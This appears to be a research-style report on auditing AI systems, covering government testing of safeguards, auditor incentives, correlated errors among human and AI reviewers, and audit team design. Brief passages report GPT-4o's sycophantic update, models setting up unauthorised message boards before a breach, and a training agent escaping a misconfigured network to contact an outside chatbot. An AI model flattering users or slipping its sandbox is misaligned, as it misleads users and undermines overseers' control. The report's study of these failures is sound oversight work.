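UK AISI had much deeper access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections on request and did not ban the testers' accounts. Over several months, UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product, enforcement and filter training.

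Testers from US CAISI and UK AISI had similar access to Anthropic's systems, including the scores that its filters gave each message. One of their findings led the company to redesign the structure of its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic concluded that deeper access had led to more sophisticated findings, and that long collaborations exposed more complex flaws than single evaluations did.

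That judgement is credible, because the company could compare the reports it received, but neither company ran a second team with less access. CAISI's findings are a reason for some caution, because OpenAI mentions no special access to ChatGPT Agent beyond the early look. Skill and persistence may have mattered more there. OpenAI also notes that some of UK AISI's findings would have been much harder for real attackers to reach. Deep access can therefore turn up some flaws with little practical importance, at least until attackers improve.

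Government testers don't depend on the company for money, but they do work for the government. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's AI safety centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose their own auditors and often paid them less than a proper audit would have cost.

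Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a different audit system for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, rather than letting the plant choose as before, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. A technical agency repeated a random sample of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

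Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to do this. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the two systems. The same auditors, with the same training and instruments, reported different things when their incentives changed, so the new system did not simply attract more honest people. But the experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from ending the plants' choice of auditor and how much from the repeat measurements or the better pay.

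Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries. AI evaluation resembles the old system in that the developer usually decides who gets access and on what terms. An evaluator that takes no fee may still soften its wording to be invited back, as METR acknowledged. In an AI version of the reform, a third party could assign evaluators, pay them from a common fund and ask a second team to repeat some of their tests.

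The main difficulty would be repeating the tests. A second inspector can measure the same chimney's emissions and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two AI evaluators may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and the model's behaviour may change between their tests. There are also far fewer qualified AI evaluators to assign at random. Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently knew, or could easily have measured, what they failed to report, so better incentives would do less for an AI evaluator who honestly doesn't notice a flaw.

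### Outsiders without an invitation

Most people who find a flaw have no agreement with the developer. UK AISI's testers could attack a model for months without losing their accounts, but an academic who does the same may break the terms of service, lose access or face legal action. She also gains little by reporting what she finds, so she may be better off keeping quiet.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adopting practices from software security for reporting flaws in AI systems. Researchers would follow agreed rules and submit standard reports. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not only security holes, and promise not to take legal action against people who followed the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone it affects, since a flaw in one company's model often appears in others.

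The browser bounties show that outsiders will report thousands of real flaws when they have permission and a reward. They don't show that legal protection alone would have the same effect, and such protection wouldn't give anyone access to logs or training data. Broad programmes would also attract more reports that are wrong or trivial. A developer can reasonably ask for evidence that a failure recurs, but requiring a full explanation would exclude many of the users and patients whose reports are most distinctive.

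There is already a well-established way to report security flaws. Under a November 2025 policy, OpenAI assigns public identification numbers to vulnerabilities that outsiders report in its products, if the flaws could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. These criteria don't cover a chatbot giving the wrong dose of a drug or an insulting answer.

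### Flaws that people noticed before anyone acted

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, praise bad ideas, validate doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the episode a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company's automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some internal expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

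They had not named the problem as flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and a vague unease, and it relied on the metrics. Users soon posted many examples of the model's absurd praise on social media. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with the model but couldn't explain it well enough to stop the release, and more access would not have helped. The model's flattery also raised its scores on the company's measurements, because people often like being flattered, at least at first. OpenAI later called the release a mistake and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

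There may also have been early signs before the attack on Hugging Face. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also points to early signs in its headline. METR did not examine who had noticed this behaviour or why nobody stopped it, because the agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards.

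Employees who notice a flaw also have to consider what will happen to them if they keep raising it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

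The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record doesn't show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, but doing so can also frighten colleagues who have done nothing wrong. METR's investigators relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to understand the records they had received. If employees become unsure what they may tell an evaluator, future investigators could understand less, even with similar records.

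## How much a second team adds when both miss the same flaws

Suppose engineers have audited a hospital's chatbot and missed half its flaws, and the hospital hires a second team that also misses half. If the flaws the first team missed are no harder than average for the second team to find, only a quarter of all the flaws will get past both. But if the second team also consists of engineers, it will probably miss many of the same flaws, such as a wrong dose, so more than a quarter will get past both.

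### The chance that both teams miss a flaw

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) covers how often separately written programs fail at the same time. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program.

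Take one flaw, and let *a* be the first team's chance of missing it and *b* the second team's. If the teams work separately, the chance that both miss it is *a* × *b*. Both *a* and *b* vary from flaw to flaw, so the chance that both teams miss a randomly chosen flaw is the average of *ab* over all the flaws, written E[*ab*]. The covariance of *a* and *b* is

Cov(*a*, *b*) = E[*ab*] − E[*a*]E[*b*],

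which is positive when the flaws that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for it. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*).

The first term is the simple product of the two miss rates. The covariance is the correction for shared or opposite blind spots.

Two teams work separately if, for any particular flaw, one team's success or failure doesn't affect the other's chances of finding it. They are no longer separate if the second team reads the first team's report. Even teams that work separately can have correlated misses, because a flaw that one team misses is probably hard to find, and the other team is therefore more likely to miss it too.

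Suppose half the chatbot's flaws are code faults and half are clinical errors. The engineers miss 20% of the code faults and 80% of the clinical errors, while a team of clinicians misses 80% of the code faults and 20% of the clinical errors. Each team misses half the flaws overall. Two engineering teams with the same miss rates would together leave (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) / 2, or 34%, of the flaws unfound. The engineers and clinicians would together leave (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 2, or 16%, unfound.

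The hospital could also look for better engineers. If the second engineering team missed 10% of the code faults and 70% of the clinical errors, the two teams together would still miss (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) / 2, or 29%, of the flaws.

| Second team | Misses on its own | Simple product | Both teams miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally good engineers | 50% | 25% | 34% |
| Better engineers | 40% | 20% | 29% |
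| Clinicians | 50% | 25% | 16% |

The better engineers find more flaws than the clinicians do, but the first team has already found most of those flaws. Even a team that missed no code faults would have to cut its miss rate on clinical errors to 40% to add as much as the clinicians do.

A different background doesn't make up for every weakness, though. Clinicians who missed 95% of the code faults and 60% of the clinical errors would leave the hospital with 33.5% of the flaws unfound, almost the same share as a second team of ordinary engineers would.

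The formula counts every flaw equally. Littlewood and colleagues give a version that weights each fault by how often it makes the program fail. An auditor could weight flaws by severity in the same way.

### Code checkers and testers on railway software

The same paper tests the idea on data from an experiment with railway signalling programs. The experimenters trained one group of computer science students to check programs by reading the code and another to test programs by running them. Each student then examined two programs, each seeded with eight faults taken from real signalling work. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

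Some faults were much easier for one group to find. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers missed one fault, while 28% of the testers and 81% of the checkers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues used these rates to calculate what share of the faults two people would both miss.

| Pair | First program | Second program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
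| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, by simple product | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program, the covariance was negative, so the mixed pair missed fewer flaws than the product of the two groups' miss rates would predict. In the first, the covariance was slightly positive, meaning the groups had somewhat similar blind spots, but the mixed pair still did best. Two teams can therefore be worth combining even when their blind spots are somewhat similar.

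The students did not work in pairs, so these figures rely on the assumption that the two members of a pair would work separately. There were only 16 faults, and the experimenters chose ones that either method could find. Real systems also contain flaws that one of the methods can't find, so a mixed pair might be more valuable than it was here.

The data also suggest that the chatbot example underestimates how many clinical errors both engineering teams would miss, because it treats all such errors as equally hard for them. When Littlewood and colleagues sorted the 16 faults into two classes and used only the class averages, the estimated share that two checkers would both miss fell from 24.4% to 20.7%. Averaging left out the differences within each class, including the hardest faults, which two similar reviewers are most likely to miss together.

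### Programs that failed together

The most famous evidence of shared mistakes comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer when the programs disagree. Its advocates hoped that the teams would make unrelated mistakes, so that a majority would almost never be wrong.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

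Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them, measured at one of the points, is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

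The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, an advocate of the method at UCLA, and his former students. They objected that the programmers were students on a course, the problem was too small to allow much variety, the programs had received too little testing, and nobody had imposed a proper development method. They also said their own experiment with six programs had produced few identical faults.

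In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Like theirs, the UCLA programs were written by students and were small by industrial standards. More importantly, the UCLA team had counted identical faults but apparently never tested whether the programs failed independently. That count can miss shared failures, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, whose researchers included one of the critics, tested for independence and, like Knight and Leveson, found that the programs did not fail independently.

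Those answers deal with most of the objections, but not the one about students, because none of these experiments used professional programmers. Professionals might make fewer shared mistakes or, as Knight and Leveson suggest, more. The one participant in their study with over ten years of professional experience wrote a program that failed on some of the same inputs as a beginner's. The argument continued for years. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later paper by Cai, Lyu (one of the critics) and Vouk, still called the question debatable.

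Extra versions still helped on average in the experiment. Three programs voting together failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some of the trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average improvement isn't guaranteed for any particular team.

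A mistake that many programmers make may also be one that many testers fail to look for. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. Auditing a program is different from writing one, so a reviewer might still notice a missing case that she would have forgotten herself, though this evidence is not encouraging.

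### AI models that make the same mistakes

Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in writing many versions of the same program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). AI has also made it cheap to hire many reviewers, but this helps only if they don't all miss the same flaws.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

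Models from the same company agreed on more of their mistakes, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. If that still holds for today's models, the strongest reviewers may also make the most similar mistakes. Part of the pattern could come from errors in the answer key, since the best models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong together. Models will also choose a plausible wrong option more often than a silly one, so agreement above a third doesn't prove that they share training data or methods.

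These percentages count only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not joint miss rates. They are more useful for judging how much confidence agreement should add. If two AI reviewers call the same answer safe, the second verdict adds less confidence than one from a reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the first's.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026), Kohli measured how much less a panel of models adds when its members make the same mistakes. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority of 100 human annotators determined the right answer for each pair.

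The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. To turn this into an effective number of reviewers, suppose that each of *k* reviewers has errors with variance σ² and that any two reviewers' errors correlate at *r*. The sum of their errors contains *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of their average error:

σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

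The average error of *m* independent reviewers has variance σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, *m* is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, so the nine models were equivalent to roughly two independent ones. With the same average correlation, *m* would be 1.95 for five judges and could not exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, for a panel of any size.

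The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. Qwen3-32B did so by 6.5 percentage points on the first set, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.5 points on the second. A company can't just use the best judge, because it needs an answer key to know which one that is.

Kohli puts the effective number for human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three sets, which suggests that people's errors are less alike. But the answer key is biased towards the humans, because a mistake that most people make counts as the right answer.

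The effective number describes a panel that votes or averages its scores. In an audit, one good report of a flaw is often enough, so it is more useful to know how often all the judges were wrong together. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, or about 5%. If the judges had been independent, that should have happened less than once. The 5% is still far below the 28% to 36% that each judge got wrong alone.

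Voting can also waste the advantage of a mixed team. If an engineer, a clinician and a patient each find flaws that the other two miss, a rule requiring two of them to agree will throw out most of what they find. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note that, under majority voting, a mixture of methods can do worse than a single method.

Running one model many times helps even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small open models to estimate quantities and averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of each. Averaging 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' errors on each question had been independent and centred on the true value, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

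The copies worked separately, and on any one question their deviations from the model's usual answer were unrelated. But the usual answer itself was often far off, and averaging can't correct that. Three rounds of debate reduced the copies' disagreement by 93% but left this shared error almost unchanged, so their agreement didn't indicate accuracy. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, but no mixture was significantly better than a team of the best model alone.

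Both studies used tasks with one right answer, and neither asked the models to look for flaws. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* compares experts and models as readers of cancer research, a task closer to auditing. The models' answers were more alike than the experts' answers, and the models tended to leave out the same points, such as whether the sample was large enough and which country the study came from.

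But the four models came from only two companies, so some were closely related. The overlap figures also come from 75 long answers on several topics, not only the papers' limitations, and GPT-5, one of the four models, scored them. In cross-model code review, too, it is hard to tell whether a second model helps because it is different from the first or because it is better.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

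Auditors can use the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose that one team finds 40 flaws, a second finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the first team's detection rate is about 40%, so its 40 findings suggest a total of 40 / 0.4, or 100. In general,

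estimated total = first team's findings × second team's findings / shared findings.

The two teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 of an estimated 100 remain. Even if every assumption holds, chance makes that estimated total uncertain by about 20 either way.

The riskiest assumption is that the second team's findings are a fair sample of all the flaws. If both teams find the same easy flaws, the overlap will be large, the first team's detection rate will look too high, and the estimated total will be too low. If the teams specialise in different flaws, the estimate will be too high. To see how large these errors can be, suppose the chatbot in the earlier example has 100 flaws, so the engineers and clinicians find 50 each.

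| | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated unfound | Actually unfound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two engineering teams | 34 | 74 | 8 | 34 |
| Engineers and clinicians | 16 | 156 | 72 | 16 |

The hospital would far underestimate the number of remaining flaws if it hired two engineering teams, and far overestimate it if it hired engineers and clinicians. An estimate based on two similar teams is therefore best read as a minimum. If the teams with 40 and 30 findings had similar training, more than 42 flaws probably remain.

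Recording errors also distort the estimate. If ten of the first team's 40 reports were false alarms that the second team didn't share, the estimate should have been 75 instead of 100. If the auditors failed to notice that three more pairs of reports described the same flaw, it should have been 80. The teams must also have had the same chance to find each flaw. Google fixes Chromium bugs as reports come in, which is one reason the rediscovery rates for those bugs can't be used this way.

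### How quickly extra reviewers stop helping

Nielsen and Landauer (1993) proposed a widely used formula for the number of people needed to evaluate an interface. If one evaluator finds a share *p* of the problems, then *n* evaluators working separately should find

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a *p* of 0.31, five evaluators would find about 84% of the problems. The formula is correct if every problem is equally easy to find. If some are harder than others, it overestimates the share found, because the first evaluators find most of the easy problems and those left for each new evaluator are harder. For the same reason, two engineering teams together miss a larger share of flaws than the product of their miss rates.

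The engineering teams find half the flaws on average, so *p* is 0.5. But they find 80% of the code faults and 20% of the clinical errors.

| Engineering teams | Share found according to the formula | Share actually found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 66% |
| 5 | 97% | 84% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 95% |

After five engineering teams have looked, almost all the remaining flaws are clinical errors, and each additional engineering team finds only a fifth of those left. One team of engineers and one of clinicians would together have found 84% of the flaws, the same share as the five engineering teams.

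Littlewood and colleagues prove that when some faults are harder to find than others, two applications of one method both miss a fault more often than the simple product of their miss rates predicts. The excess equals the variance of the miss rate across faults, so it disappears only if every fault is equally hard to find. The AI auditor that read each Python function eight times also fell short, catching only half as many faults as the simple product predicted.

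Estimates of *p* also tend to be too high, because researchers usually calculate it from the problems that somebody found, which leaves out the ones everyone missed. A small trial with similar evaluators can therefore produce a high *p* and a reassuring curve while a whole class of flaws goes unnoticed.

### Does diversity beat ability?

In the chatbot example, clinicians were a better second team than stronger engineers. Hong and Page made a broader claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated agents looking for the highest number on a large ring of random numbers. Each agent had its own set of step sizes and moved whenever a step led to a higher number. When it got stuck, the next agent took over from there. Groups of randomly chosen agents did slightly better on average than groups of the best individual performers.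 The best performers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in similar places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on these main premises:

- Everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better, and nobody exchanges a solution for a worse one.
- Nobody can reach the best solution alone from every starting point.
- Wherever the group gets stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the pool can improve on it.
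- One type of problem solver is better on average than every other type.

The theorem then compares two groups from a very large pool that contains many copies of each type. The top performers are all copies of the single best type, so they all get stuck at the same point. A large enough random group contains every type, so someone can always take the next step, and the group reaches the best solution.

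In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She argued that the theorem is trivial once stated in plain words, because it compares copies of one agent that sometimes fails with a group that is assumed never to fail. She also found a counterexample to the theorem as published, which can be ruled out by adding the premise that no two solutions are equally good. She argued that the simulation showed the value of randomness rather than diversity. Computer scientists already use randomness to keep search programs from getting stuck.

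Daniel Singer gives a good answer to the last objection in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). He deliberately chose groups of agents with many different step sizes and found that they also did well. Randomness had helped mainly because it produced variety. The charge that the theorem is trivial is harder to answer, but a theorem with an easy proof is still true, so it is more useful to ask whether its premises fit the case.

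These premises fit auditing poorly. The first would mean that everyone recognises a flaw once somebody points it out, but the hospital's lawyers may want to keep the answer that insults sickle cell patients. The third would mean that for every flaw in a system, someone in the pool of available auditors can find it. A real audit team is also small, and a random group of three could easily leave out the one kind of expert it needs.

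Another reply limits the claim without rejecting it. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues made the simulated problems less random, so that what worked in one place tended to work nearby. On these problems, groups of top performers often did better than random groups. In auditing, ability seems to carry over within a field but not between fields. An engineer who is good at finding dropped pages will probably be good at finding other code faults, but that skill won't help her notice that a dose is wrong.

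## Choosing an audit team

A company that wants engineers, attackers, clinicians and patients to examine its product also has to decide when each group starts and what it may see. Some flaws arise during training, months before an outsider would normally test the model. Others show up only once many people are using it.

### How companies staff their testing

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next one. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the checks at each stage.

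| Stage | Main ways of finding flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Research, on isolated computers | Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out, and monitors check everything the model produces |
| Use by OpenAI's own staff | Tests for particular failures, replays of past coding sessions, monitoring of real work |
| Release to the public | Automated attacks, outside testers for the most capable models, investigations of suspicious users |

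Much of this is automated. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training exercise got through a badly configured part of the network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work about two hours after that, which suggests that people took longer to decide what to do than the monitor took to find the problem.

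OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also proposed requiring staff to write structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft. Even an imperfect safety case would help auditors, because they could look for flawed steps in its argument.

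OpenAI recruits outsiders to test its models on subjects its own staff don't know well. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad et al., 2025) describes the process. The company first decides which risks to explore, then looks for people with the relevant knowledge. It also chooses which version of the model they test and what instructions they get. Outside testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found, for example, that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. This finding supports using outsiders, but a company that recruits people to match the risks it has already thought of may miss people who would have thought of others.

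Outside experts also don't decide what happens to their findings. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

Security testing teams increasingly combine insiders, outsiders and AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work alongside its staff and use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences.

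Embedded evaluators, a newer addition, belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company with much of an employee's access. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started on these terms (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team has six members, according to a Ukrainian report (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Anthropic can't block the team's reports. It can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

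OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Critics quickly pointed out that this was less than Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had narrow assignments, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

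Von Arx's point about employees is strong because they can tell an evaluator what to look for. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on risk.

All four of OpenAI's assessors specialise in AI. They are somewhat independent and very skilled at studying models, but there is no reason to expect them to notice a wrong drug dose.

### What companies promise and what the rules require

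AI companies' written promises give little guidance on who should look for unexpected flaws. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks, including through open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for anything that might be wrong. Most frameworks concentrate on dangers the company has already listed, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies that don't commit to open-ended testing also don't commit to any level of expertise for the people who would do it.

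Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company that adopted the best practice any of its peers had promised on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have made much better promises even then.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be less or more than they do. They also date from December 2025, and some of the companies' documents are now outdated. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

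The European Union has the most specific rules on who should evaluate a model. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own staff, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code also comes closer than the other rules to specifying a mix of evaluators, since it asks for teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question.

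Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document for complying with the Act. But the code is about large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so most of the hospital chatbot's flaws fall outside it.

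American rules require less. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is unclear. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports strengthening public institutions so they can evaluate models before release.

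The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news site Transformer published in December 2026. Even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### Matching flaws to finders

None of these rules specifies which testers a company should use to find which flaws. The table below suggests pairings based on the experiments and cases in the earlier sections. In the last column, "AI" marks evidence from AI systems or AI reviewers, and "analogy" marks evidence from ordinary software or usability testing.

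| Flaw | Who looks first | Partner they need | Access | Stage | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code that does the wrong thing | The author, then a reviewer at least as capable | Someone who knows what it should do | Code and specification | Before each change goes in | AI |
| A way past a safety filter | Attack specialists, automated attackers | Builders who can switch off single safeguards | Outputs, filter scores | Before release and after changes | AI |
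| A security hole in the surrounding software | In-house security staff and their tools | Bounty hunters | Code for staff, the product for hunters | Development, then after release | Mostly analogy |
| Wrong specialist advice | Domain experts | Someone practised at probing models | Outputs | Before release | AI for the errors, analogy for the experts' advantage |
| An insult or stereotype | The people it concerns | Analysts who can test thousands of cases | Outputs | Before and after release | AI, but weak |
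| A rare failure in long or everyday use | Staff who use the model, then the public | Engineers who can read the logs | Outputs and logs | Internal use, then after release | AI |
| A bad habit learned in training | The training team | Embedded evaluators | Training records, earlier versions | Training | AI, a few cases |

The sixth row draws partly on a case from July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a few employees tried a model trained for long tasks and found new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Ordinary use by employees therefore worked as an audit, but it was also risky because the model was already doing real work.

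The stage column has the least supporting evidence. No study in the earlier sections compared what the same testers found when they started at different times, so the column gives the earliest point at which someone should be able to see each flaw.

### Ten auditors for a medical assistant

Suppose a company is about to release a medical assistant much like the hospital's chatbot, and can pay ten people to audit it. The assistant has 100 flaws: 40 code faults, 20 ways past the filter, 25 clinical errors and 15 insulting answers. The percentages below are the chance that one auditor finds a given flaw of each kind. All figures are invented.

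| | Code faults | Ways past the filter | Clinical errors | Insulting answers | Flaws one person finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | 40% | 15% | 3% | 3% | 20 |
| Security specialist | 15% | 40% | 2% | 3% | 15 |
| Clinician | 2% | 5% | 30% | 10% | 11 |
| Patient | 1% | 2% | 5% | 30% | 7 |

A company that tested candidates one at a time would hire ten engineers, because each engineer finds almost twice as many flaws as a clinician and three times as many as a patient.

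If the auditors work separately and all flaws of one kind are equally hard, their chances of missing a flaw multiply, as they did for two teams. Ten engineers all miss a given clinical error with probability 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. For a team of three engineers, two security specialists, three clinicians and two patients, the figure is

0.97³ × 0.98² × 0.70³ × 0.95² ≈ 27%.

| Flaws found | Code faults | Ways past the filter | Clinical errors | Insulting answers | Total |
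| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten engineers | 39.8 | 16.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 66 |
| Mixed team | 34.2 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 10.4 | 79 |

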